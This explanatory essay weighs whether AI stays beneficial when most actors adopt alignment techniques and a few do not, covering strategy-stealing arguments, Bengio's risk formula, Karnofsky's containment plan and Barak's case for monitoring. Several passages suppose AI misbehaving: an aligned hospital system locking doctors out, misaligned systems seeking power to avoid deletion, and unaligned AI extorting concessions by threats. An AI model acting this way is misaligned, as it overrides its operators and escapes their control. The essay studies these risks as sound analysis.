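# Would AI be beneficial if most actors adopted alignment techniques and some did not?

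## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. The field exists because developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. An *alignment technique* is a method for making a system pursue the aims, and respect the limits, that its developer intends. Suppose researchers find techniques that work, even for systems more capable than people. Nothing would force every company, government and individual with access to AI to use them. Would AI still be beneficial if most of them used these techniques and some did not?

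People who build AI have argued since at least 2015 that it would be beneficial even if some actors did not adopt alignment techniques. They expect most people and organisations to mean well, to use these techniques once they exist, and together to outweigh the rest. Critics reply that nobody can rely on this when so many companies, states and individuals will have powerful AI, because a few malicious or careless ones may be enough to do enormous damage.

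Whether anyone will develop working techniques is a separate dispute. The essay *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* puts the chance at about 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after allowing for the views of more pessimistic thinkers, partly because nobody profits from a powerful system that does not reliably do what they want. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, is far less confident. He writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody currently knows how to make a system smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. The optimists' claim assumes that working techniques exist, and critics can accept that assumption without giving up their objection.

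### Obedience and good behaviour

An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good. For example, a system might be able to read software, find security flaws and carry out long jobs without supervision. A hospital could tell it to search the hospital's own network for weaknesses and repair them. An extortionist could tell an identical copy to search the same network, lock the patient records and draft a ransom demand. If both copies understand and follow their instructions, both are intent-aligned.

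The two cases could differ in whether the system has *safeguards*, which are measures that make it refuse, block or report harmful requests. A safeguard works by making the system disobey its user. Developers can use alignment techniques to build safeguards, because the techniques are partly meant to make systems respect the developer's limits. But a system can be very obedient and have no safeguards.

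The extortionist's attack is *misuse*, which is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. If the hospital's copy locked the doctors out of the network to protect it, that would be *misalignment*, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developer or operator intended. Better alignment techniques make such a lockout less likely, but they do not by themselves stop the extortionist, who wants a reliable tool as much as the hospital does. *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* expresses less optimism about malicious use than about alignment, because no one is trying to make the engineers who align a system to its operator fail, whereas criminals work against any measure meant to stop them.

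### The premises

Written out in full, the optimistic claim has four premises:

1. Working alignment techniques exist.
2. Most of the people and organisations that control AI mean well.
3. Those who mean well will adopt the techniques.
4. Their adoption is enough to make AI beneficial overall, whatever the others do.

If we grant that the techniques exist, the remaining premises need quite different kinds of evidence. Surveys and behavioural experiments can show how many people mean well, but not whether a well-meaning company under commercial pressure will pay for precautions. Judging that requires models of competition, the record of AI developers, and the history of safeguards in other technologies.

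The claim depends mostly on the premise that adoption is enough, and more kinds of evidence bear on it. Formal arguments for the premise include Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that humans can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. In some formal models, however, a few actors undo the work of many. Data on how far capable models spread show how many people could do harm. Experiments that set attackers against defenders, and records of real incidents, give some evidence about which side wins. The premise could also fail without anyone intending harm. *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* notes that a world of AIs, each faithful to its own operator, might still drift in directions that nobody intended, much as economies do.

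### Who has made the claim

OpenAI's founders came close to this claim when they announced the organisation, then a non-profit laboratory, on 11 December 2015. They wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to spread broadly and evenly, but copies of the announcement differ on whether safety should limit that spread. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, both quote the phrase "as is possible safely". The announcement now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) has only "as possible".

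Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's two co-chairs, explained the reasoning in remarks that Elektor Magazine quoted. He said humanity protects itself against a Dr Evil because "most humans are good" and can collectively contain the bad ones, and he thought it likely that a great many AIs would stop "the occasional bad actors" in the same way. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, answered with a parable. To prevent any one country from monopolising atomic weapons, well-meaning elites send every household in the world instructions for building a cheap one, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins. In the parable, one household can destroy a city and its neighbours' bombs protect nobody. Whether AI is like that is in dispute, so the parable illustrates the objection without proving it. According to Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg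 just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, OpenAI itself backtracked on open release because openness was "just not wise".

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the claim in an interview with TIME on 26 January 2024. The interviewer asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that urge into an AI. LeCun replied that "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the smarter, good systems that would take down the bad ones to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that the police keep a legal monopoly even though many Americans own very powerful weapons, and that he considers those weapons a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. This does not answer the objection, because police can restrain an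 armed public when they can bring more force than the offender, as they usually can, and the interviewer was asking whether good AIs would have that advantage.

LeCun explained to TIME why he expected the advantage. If developers open the technology as widely as possible, he said, progress will be as fast as possible and the bad guys will "always trail behind". In March 2024, he added on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that people are "fundamentally good" and that bad people will not have better technology than good people. He also expected that nobody would make a sudden leap, because news of a breakthrough spreads quickly. His example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which others reproduced within three months. But while rapid spread keeps any one actor from getting far ahead, it also lets bad actors catch up sooner.

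Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a third version of the argument in a 2024 letter defending *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. As TIME reported, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will be able to use their greater computing power to police less sophisticated actors. He also said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe, and by July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he was writing that Meta would have to choose carefully which models to open. Meta moved back towards openness in August 2026, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised those of a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) suggested a commercial motive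 as well, since Meta's recent models had fallen short of its rivals'.

Zuckerberg states his case most fully in *The Future is for Everyone*, the Meta essay dated 10 August 2026 that came with the release. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where AI would help repair every system if everyone had it. He concludes that once billions of people use agents aligned to their own goals, this "should be sufficient" for a safe future. By alignment he means helping each person pursue their own goals within "important legal and safety boundaries". That is close to intent alignment, so protecting the hospital from the extortionist depends entirely on those boundaries.

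Zuckerberg's argument changes when he turns to biology. Having a lawyer helps a person respond to someone else's lawyer, but being able to design a pathogen does not protect a person from someone else's pathogen. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem, and he proposes controls on physical materials and faster approval of cures. These policies may be sensible, but by proposing them he admits, or comes close to admitting, that giving everyone the same capability does not make every field safer.

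Altman relied on good actors outnumbering bad ones, LeCun on their having better technology, and Zuckerberg, in 2024, on their having more computing power. If computing power decides the matter, a majority of decent people offers little protection by itself, and much depends on who owns the data centres. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute raised roughly this objection when he told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would use open models to hold on to power. The 2026 essay relies less on goodness, since its argument is that people with competing interests will check one another whether or not they are kind. But it still requires the defenders to have more power and resources than the bad actors.

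### Bengio's replies

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answers an imaginary sceptic who asks why anyone in their right mind would tell a computer to destroy humanity. He points to genocides and wars as evidence that people can be very malicious and irrational. Even if most people are compassionate and ethical, he argues, major harm follows once a few with violent or misguided intentions get hold of very dangerous technology. He mentions ChaosGPT, a joke project in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity. It was harmless because the AI was not competent enough, so it doesn't show that a more capable one would be safe. The FAQ also sketches a formula for the overall risk, in which it is enough for "someone on Earth" to give the wrong instruction.

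The sceptic then suggests that good AIs could defend people against bad ones. Bengio largely agrees, and says safe AIs could detect pathogens, strengthen computer networks and track fraud. But they would first have to be made safe, and he would not trust them alone as a "silver bullet". Working alignment techniques would meet the safety requirement, but the defenders might still lose. According to AISafety.info's *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?*, the defending AI must keep a strong strategic advantage all the time. Its chances depend on whether the technology favours attack (infecting people may be much easier than curing them) and on the *alignment tax*, the extra cost, delay or loss of capability that comes with making a system aligned. AISafety.info adds that if a group of defending AIs gained such an advantage, the result could be an extreme concentration of power.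 This is a problem for LeCun and Zuckerberg, who favour open models largely to prevent such a concentration.

Finally, the sceptic argues that limiting access would deprive the world of a diverse majority of safe AIs. Bengio concedes that a large and varied set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" should help against a rogue one. He worries most that somebody could find a better algorithm, run it on existing computing power, and get a system far more intelligent than all the others. Whoever operates it would then hold "something like dynamite", and the majority's weaker systems might offer little protection. He would therefore restrict access to superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and have international organisations develop the most powerful ones.

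So the two researchers disagree less about human nature than about how quickly and evenly AI will progress. LeCun expects gradual advances that everyone soon shares, and under those conditions Bengio's own concession largely supports the optimistic claim. Zuckerberg, however, accepts in his 2026 essay that there is a danger of a sudden jump. He writes that an AI that improves itself could in theory get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity, and so outmatch everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposes that several laboratories reach self-improving AI at about the same time, devote most of their computing power to people's individual goals, and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. This would be hard for competitors who, by his own account, find even a two-month lead incredibly valuable.

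Other critics doubted that anyone could control such systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, who called for governments to pause advanced AI development. But it also quotes Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who does not admire Zuckerberg but agreed with him that shared access to open AI matters for protection against AI-assisted hacking.

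### Who stays outside the majority

"Some did not" covers several sorts of people. A *bad actor* intends serious harm, or seeks power at others' expense. A *careless actor* means no harm but skips precautions because of haste, cost or disbelief in the risk. Bengio's FAQ covers both, distinguishing the person who deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic goal from the person whose instructions leave it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. In his later essay, he says companies become careless because the risks are so uncertain that developers easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time. The profit motive encourages this, as it did at drug companies in the days of thalidomide.

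States and firms with rival aims fit neither description neatly. A government that uses AI to oppress its population or dominate its neighbours may be extremely careful and may believe it is acting for the good of its people. Bengio expects such states and firms to cause trouble even if someone solves the technical problem of controlling AI, because we don't yet have the political institutions to keep a company or a government from abusing the power AI would give it.

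Calling all of these actors non-adopters is also slightly misleading. The careless firm does go without alignment techniques, but the authoritarian government and the extortionist will want them badly because both need systems that obey. They reject any safeguard that would make the system refuse them. If alignment techniques became cheaper and easier to use, most careless actors might therefore adopt them, but the change might do nothing about the others or even help them.

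### Beneficial on balance, or free of catastrophe

The word "beneficial" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI's gains exceed its harms or, more strictly, that AI also causes no catastrophe. LeCun's comparison with the printing press, made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, supports only the weaker sense. He argued that the press made the Enlightenment possible and also brought Europe some 200 years of religious conflict, yet nobody today would say that its overall effect was negative. This may well be right, but the people making that judgement are descendants of those who survived, and Europe recovered from the conflict.

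In his FAQ, Bengio calls the survival of humanity "a low bar", because technologies have done widespread harm without coming close to ending the species. He argues in a later essay that medical breakthroughs that double life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom, when a slower route could deliver the same cures somewhat later. A well-meaning majority using alignment techniques could plausibly produce the breakthroughs, but preventing the catastrophe is harder because it depends on what the remaining few can do and whether anyone can stop them in time. Zuckerberg promises a future that is both "positive and safe", so his version of the claim requires preventing catastrophe as well as producing benefits.

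## The argument that a majority with aligned AI keeps control

Altman, LeCun and Zuckerberg supported their optimism with comparisons to police forces and lawyers. A more exact version of the argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* that, under certain conditions, a large majority can secure a share of the outcome that matches its size. Paul Christiano (2019) then asked in *The strategy-stealing assumption* how far this reasoning would hold if people shared the world with AI systems that had their own aims.

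Suppose that humans hold 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AI holds 1 per cent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and every group uses the AI's own methods to gain influence. None of these 100 equal parties has a reason to expect more influence than the others, so the humans together can expect to end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future. This is called the strategy-stealing argument, after a type of proof about games in which one player uses a strategy that the other player could have used.

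*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains the idea with money. A hedge fund with a million dollars accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. It splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of the competitor's size, each of which invests as the competitor does, and on average the nine keep 90 per cent of the combined wealth. But if the competitor triples its money every year while the fund only doubles its own, the competitor's share approaches 100 per cent. At those rates, even a competitor that started with 1 per cent would overtake everyone else combined in the twelfth year. A large majority therefore won't keep its advantage for long unless it can grow as fast as the minority.

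### Taylor's proof

In a *unit-sum game*, each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so a player can gain only at the expense of others. The shares may also depend on something nobody knows in advance, such as which natural resource will become valuable. The game is *symmetric* if players' identities don't affect their shares, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. A *coalition* is a set of players who plan together, and it may choose its actions at random.

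Let k be a whole number greater than 1. Taylor proves that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The coalition must know how its opponents choose their actions, meaning the probabilities they use and not the actions they end up taking. With 100 players, ten of them opponents, k is 10 and the proof goes as follows:

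1. Treat the ten opponents as a single coalition, which is the worst case for the majority.
2. Divide the majority's 90 players into nine groups of ten.
3. Let each group draw its actions at random, independently of the other groups, with the same probabilities as the opponents.
4. The game now contains ten groups of the same size that behave in the same way. Because the game is symmetric, they all expect the same share.
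5. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects a tenth. The opponents get one tenth and the majority gets nine.

A majority that doesn't divide evenly into groups of the opponents' size can lose. In one example, five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other split the money. Two allies agree that one will choose red and the other blue. If the remaining three all choose blue, the allies pay one dollar and collect four. If the three split two to one, the allies still come out 50 cents ahead, so the three lose whatever they do. When the payments are converted into shares of a fixed prize, the three players, who are 60 per cent of the total, can get no more than half. As a reader of Taylor's post pointed out, there are games in which a coalition of nearly two thirds gets no more than half, so nobody can improve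 on her guarantee. The problem disappears for a majority of 99 per cent, but it is a reason not to rely on a narrow one.

The theorem is also weaker than it may seem. Another objection under the post was that it amounts to saying that a large majority can expect not to lose, and Taylor agreed that it guarantees only a share proportional to the coalition's size. That share is an average, so an expected 99 per cent could mean that the majority certainly keeps 99 per cent, or that it has a 99 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Either would satisfy someone who asks only whether AI's gains exceed its harms, but the second includes a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

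### What has to be true outside the game

The proof requires symmetry, a fixed total, and strategies that the majority can copy. Symmetry means that equal resources give everyone equal opportunities, so each player must represent an equal amount of money, computing power or influence rather than a person.

Copying is harder in practice than in the game. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances, such as location. A company that owns a site beside a hydroelectric dam can build a data centre there, but a company in a desert gains nothing by copying that plan. It should instead copy how the first company turned its circumstances into a plan. Taylor says it is not obvious how to infer that method from a rival's behaviour, and she leaves the problem open.

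*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two ways the majority can fail to copy the minority's strategy. The majority may not understand what the minority is doing, perhaps because the minority hides it, or it may understand the strategy but be unable to carry it out. For example, a hedge fund could learn that its competitor trains a machine-learning model on market data but have no engineers who can build one. If it had the competitor's code and data, it could manage with less skilled engineers. A very able fund would need to know almost nothing about the competitor, because it could work out for itself how to make money.

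Christiano summarises this argument as the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. This is influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. An AI that spends its 1 per cent on making paperclips does not threaten the other 99 per cent, because paperclips do not help it gain more. Humans therefore only need to match the strategies that make their user more powerful.

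### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and considers lack of alignment the most important. If people could build powerful AI but could not give it aims of their choosing, an AI with strange aims could gain influence by building more systems like itself, and humans would have no equivalent way to gain influence. The optimists avoid this problem by assuming that alignment techniques work, but people also have to use them. In the comments, Christiano worries about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would move resources from the majority to the minority, so a majority that starts at 99 to 1 may shrink.

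*Human fragility* makes the contest unequal, because people need food, clean air and protection from disease, and software does not. An AI might gain from using pathogens in a war, but its human opponents could gain nothing by using them in return. A human criminal can catch the disease too, so fragility gives less of an advantage to people who misuse AI than to AI systems acting for themselves, unless those people have a vaccine or are willing to die.

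Persuasion creates another weakness. An aligned AI takes its aims from people, so an opponent can redirect it by changing what those people want. People could protect themselves by cutting off outside contact, but most would hate to live like that. Persuasion may also be *asymmetric*, meaning that some aims are easier to argue for than others. If so, two groups with equally good AI and equal budgets would not win equal numbers of converts.

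The majority may also find it hard to act together, because 99 groups of humans want different things, while copies of one AI with one simple goal have little to disagree about. In a comment categorizing Christiano's list, Lukas Finnveden adds that small groups have less reason to pay for shared benefits such as a lower risk of extinction. They benefit from larger groups' spending on safety whether or not they contribute, and can spend what they save on gaining influence. Each group in the majority has the same incentive to let others pay.

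*Recklessness*, meaning a willingness to run a higher risk of destroying the world, could help an actor get ahead. Christiano thought this was not a big deal, because causing extinction seems much easier on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that some people do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AI systems to do it. Christiano agreed that "people who want a barren universe have an advantage". Such people are few, but their advantage does not depend on their number, and the claim that good actors will outweigh bad ones has to account for them.

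### Two worked cases

People want many things besides influence over the distant future, so they may not invest everything they have in gaining it. Suppose the AI invests its entire 1 per cent in gaining influence while humans invest a tenth of their 99 per cent, which is 9.9 per cent. The AI then makes 1/10.9 of the total investment, so its expected share of the influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Humans can still expect to hold about 91 per cent.

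Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic argument intact. He is right if people set aside a tenth of their resources and let it grow, but not if they spend most of their earnings every year. Suppose resources earn 10 per cent a year, the AI reinvests all its earnings and humans reinvest a tenth of theirs. The AI's resources then grow by 10 per cent a year and the humans' by 1 per cent, so the AI overtakes them after about 54 years. Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value, if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term.

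Threats are a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose the AI can destroy everything and demands a larger share in return for not doing so. The total is no longer fixed at 100, because it falls to 0 if the AI carries out the threat. If humans start with 99 points and think there is a one-in-five chance of that happening, refusing leaves them with an expected 79. They would do better to give up anything less than about 20 points, provided that doing so ended the threat, so a party with 1 per cent of the resources could demand about twenty times what it owns.

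If the humans made the same threat to destroy everything, they would be risking 99 points to frighten an opponent with 1 point to lose, and the opponent would have little reason to believe them. They could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, which would discourage anyone who makes threats for gain but not someone who wants the destruction itself. Finnveden considers the outcome of such bargaining unpredictable, and points out that Taylor's argument requires a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

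The two cases suggest that the argument is reliable when groups compete for money, customers or computing power, because a minority that tries harder gains a moderate advantage and the majority has time to notice and respond. It seems less reliable when a small group can destroy what everyone else has, because the size of the majority then matters little. Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but is a useful approximation. In the comments, he describes it as something to assume for the sake of a larger argument, for instance that a particular design for aligned AI would lead to an acceptable outcome.

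### Can an obedient AI keep up?

Christiano wants AI systems to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that they keep people informed and let people correct them. Dai's main objection is that people make all sorts of mistakes in planning, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that simply optimises for a goal. For example, people may fail to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and then they cannot tell their AI to copy it. Dai's example was a game of chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is getting the better position but be unable to do anything about it, except by letting another program choose all the moves.

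Christiano replied that he imagines the aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and copying what it does. The AI's owner would not have to choose the strategy either. The owner could ask for something like making money while ensuring that the owner stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than saying "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Even an AI that understood nothing else about its owner could look for resources that are useful for a wide range of long-term goals.

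Dai objected that in Christiano's earlier writing, an AI that followed people's short-term preferences did things like schedule an appointment or fix a particular bug. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only components used in training, and that the deployed AI would learn from a still smarter one, whose judgements reflected everything an unaligned AI knows about which resources are useful.

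This reply answers the objection only if such a system can be built. Christiano sees providing one as the purpose of alignment, and thinks an aligned AI should be able to plan as effectively as an unaligned one. So the premise that working techniques exist has to mean that they make an AI obedient and also leave it about as capable as its unaligned rivals, which requires a very small alignment tax. If every important decision has to wait until a person understands it, the tax will be large, because each of those decisions will be delayed.

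The objection is weaker when the bad actors are human. The extortionist who attacks a hospital also has to give his AI instructions, and he may understand its plans no better than the hospital's staff understand their own AI's plans. If both sides use aligned AI of similar quality, neither gains much from the other's confusion. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* concludes optimistically that when aligned AI is about as competitive as unaligned AI, bad actors should not be able to outgrow good ones by much, so their influence should stay limited. But a person can do enormous harm without becoming powerful.

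### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

Christiano closes with the possibility that, instead of copying, the majority could use its greater resources to stop the minority. Dai had mentioned in the comments that one group could gain a large enough advantage to prevent anyone from building unaligned AI, or that the world's governments could coordinate to do so.

Another of Taylor's theorems shows how much a united majority can gain in a favourable case. In her example, each player chooses an action from a list, and those who chose the most popular action share a prize. A majority picks one action at random and all its members choose it, so the others have to guess. If the list has 1,000 actions, the others can expect no more than a thousandth of the prize between them, even if they are nearly half the players. But the majority has to keep its choice secret, and Taylor thinks a small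 coalition would find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Her proof about proportional shares avoids this problem because the majority's groups in it are no larger than the opposing coalition and need no more secrecy than it does.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, describes how containment might work in practice. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a company called Magma that could, within a year, develop AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something comparable. Karnofsky also imagines an international agency that monitors AI projects and can act against dangerous ones.

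Magma uses its lead to make its systems safe, protect them from theft and seek agreements with competitors so that nobody has to rush. Once it has powerful, aligned AI, it distributes that AI widely. The systems find and fix security flaws, report dangerous activity, and compete with less safe systems, whose developers then find it harder to make money. Magma also uses its systems to research better AI. Karnofsky hopes this will let cautious developers keep their combined advantage over dangerous ones. If they cannot, the agency might ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force.

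The plan needs a lead in time at the start and a lead in capability from then on. The six months to two years cover only the period before a rival can match Magma's first transformative system, and Karnofsky expects the effort to stay ahead to last longer. That is demanding if, as Zuckerberg suggests, competitors already prize a two-month lead. The plan also depends more on a well-meaning leader than on a well-meaning majority. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the agency are good actors who trust each other, and says he does so to explore what would be possible. If the leading company is careless, the careful companies behind it may not be able to contain it, even if they greatly outnumber it.

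Even with the lead, success is uncertain. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, two forecasters estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. One put it at 25 per cent (range 10 to 50) and the other at 56 per cent (range 42 to 78). These estimates include the chance that Magma fails to align its own AI, so they probably understate how well containment would work if the alignment techniques succeeded. Karnofsky's own later estimate falls within the second range. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity remains reckless, although he thought people were taking far more risk than they should.

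Karnofsky has argued that if aligning AI takes few resources, aligned systems may greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people could use that advantage to introduce standards and monitoring that keep misaligned ones rare. He concedes that a small minority of misaligned systems might still cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defence, as the researcher Steven Byrnes fears.

Containing careless developers would still leave bad actors whose AI does exactly what they ask. Karnofsky expects that even after the danger of misaligned AI has passed, some people and governments may use advanced technology to seize power from others. He calls the prevention of misuse relatively unexplored, and his plan covers it in much less detail than it covers companies that build dangerous AI by mistake.

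In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak does not believe that anyone will have the kind of lead that Magma has. He expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with many developers in many countries deploying it along the way. He also expects that by the time an AI can do safety research better than any human, society will already depend on AI in applications with huge potential for harm. He therefore rejects the idea of using the best AI for safety first and for everything else afterwards. He wants developers to devote a constant and "sufficiently high" fraction of their computing power to safety research, monitoring and limiting damage. Good actors would not need a lead in time for this, but they would need plenty of computing power and would have to keep devoting part of it to safety while they compete.

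Some of that computing power would go to detection, which Barak considers more important than refusal in truly dangerous cases. An attacker can keep trying an AI that only refuses harmful requests until one succeeds, whereas monitoring for dangerous activity forces the attacker to avoid notice in every request. Monitoring therefore gives defenders the advantage, at least when they can see the attacker's requests, which they can't if the attacker runs an AI on a private computer.

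Barak accepts that somebody could instruct an AI to do as much harm as possible, but argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to North Korea, whose leader he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. By his account, the country has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and probably biological and chemical weapons. Two centuries ago, such an arsenal would have let its owner dictate terms to the world. Today other countries have larger arsenals, and North Korea controls little beyond its borders.

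The comparison with North Korea supports the view that a dangerous actor won't necessarily take over when others are stronger, but it is less reassuring about how much harm that actor could do. North Korea's government wants to survive and everyone knows where it is, so the threat of retaliation gives it a reason not to use its weapons. A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about surviving and may be hard to find. The stronger countries have kept control of the world for decades, but they have not taken away North Korea's weapons, and it can still destroy several of their cities.

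## Models in which a few actors can undo the work of many

North Korea is a single country that others can watch and deter. If a million people each had an arsenal like North Korea's, they would be harder to watch and deter, and the decency of nearly all of them would offer little reassurance.

Suppose that N people each have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same small chance, q, of attempting one in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody makes an attempt is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person does is therefore

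1 − (1 − q)^N

Let q be one in a million. All the figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. If a thousand people have the means, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1 per cent a year. If a million people have them, it is about 63 per cent. The proportion of good actors is 99.9999 per cent in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the number of people who could do the damage.

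Many attempts will fail, so the calculation also has to include the share that defenders stop. Suppose there are ten attempts a year on average and defenders stop 99 per cent of them. An average of 0.1 attempts a year then succeed, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5 per cent in a year and about 63 per cent over a decade. To cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, defenders would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts, or still stop 99 per cent but reduce the attempts to about one every ten years.

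The optimists could still be right, because good actors can keep dangerous tools away from most people, discourage those who might misuse them, and build better defences. But having many good actors protects people only if they do these things well enough, and that standard is very high when a single successful misuse would be catastrophic.

### What independence leaves out

People do not decide independently, because they copy one another, and news of one attack may inspire several more. Suppose the same average of ten attempts a year came in bursts, with a hundred attempts in one year out of ten and none in the others. With the same 99 per cent defence, the average yearly chance that any attempt succeeds would fall from about 9.5 per cent to about 6.3 per cent, but in a year with a burst at least one attempt would probably succeed, and several might.

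Defences can also succeed or fail together, which makes more difference. A defence might have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attack, now and in the future, and a 1 per cent chance of stopping none. On average, it too stops 99 per cent of attacks. But if it works this year, it will work next year, so the chance of a disaster within the decade stays at about 1 per cent instead of rising to 63 per cent. Two people who both expect defenders to stop 99 per cent of attacks may therefore disagree greatly about the risk of disaster.

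The calculation also treats the quality of the defence as fixed, although attackers and defenders both learn. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers it plausible that the first misaligned AI systems to seek power will do so when they are no stronger than humanity. A system that expects its developer to delete it might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and an overconfident one might overestimate its chances. Failed attempts would warn defenders while the stakes were still fairly low, but they would also show later attackers what does not work.

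### Bengio's formula

Bengio's formula for the overall risk rests on similar reasoning. In his FAQ, Bengio asks experts to put probabilities on four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in society or regulation:

- **A:** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** If so, someone on Earth will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
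- **C:** If A is true, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** Even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defensive measures will protect us.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The middle part is the chance of deliberate misuse, careless loss of control, or both. Bengio gives no values, but if we invent probabilities of 50 per cent for A, 30 for B, 40 for C and 80 for D, the risk is 0.5 × 0.58 × 0.2, or 5.8 per cent.

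Now suppose alignment techniques work and everyone uses them, so C falls to zero. The risk drops to 3 per cent, all of it from people who want the catastrophe. If careless actors skip the techniques, C stays above zero and the risk falls less.

LeCun and Zuckerberg would probably object to the value of D. Bengio restricts D to existing defences because he is describing what happens if nobody prepares, whereas they expect widely available AI to provide new ones. If aligned AI raised D from 80 to 99 per cent in the example, the remaining risk would fall from 3 per cent to 0.15 per cent. The formula can therefore include their optimistic claim only by raising D, which Bengio ties to present-day defences.

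The formula also treats B and C as independent, although wide access to AI makes both more likely. In the example, if B never happened without C, the middle part would be 40 per cent instead of 58, and the result would change only modestly.

Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This is roughly right when attempts are rare, but the same restriction reduces the probability by a smaller factor if it comes later, when more people have access. With q at one in a million, going from a million people to a thousand cuts the chance of an attempt by a factor of about 630. If a hundred million people had access, an attempt would be practically certain, and cutting the number to a hundred thousand would still leave a chance of about 9.5 per cent.

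### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

A single failure is disastrous for some kinds of safety and unimportant for others. Economic models of *public goods*, which are benefits that a whole community shares, can describe this difference. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each family on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in at the lowest point. Under the *best-shot* rule, the largest contribution sets the level, as when several laboratories look for a cure and one of them finds it.

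Total losses from AI-assisted fraud are roughly the sum of what each fraudster steals, so protecting nine in ten potential victims prevents most of the damage, and the remaining fraudsters cannot ruin everyone.

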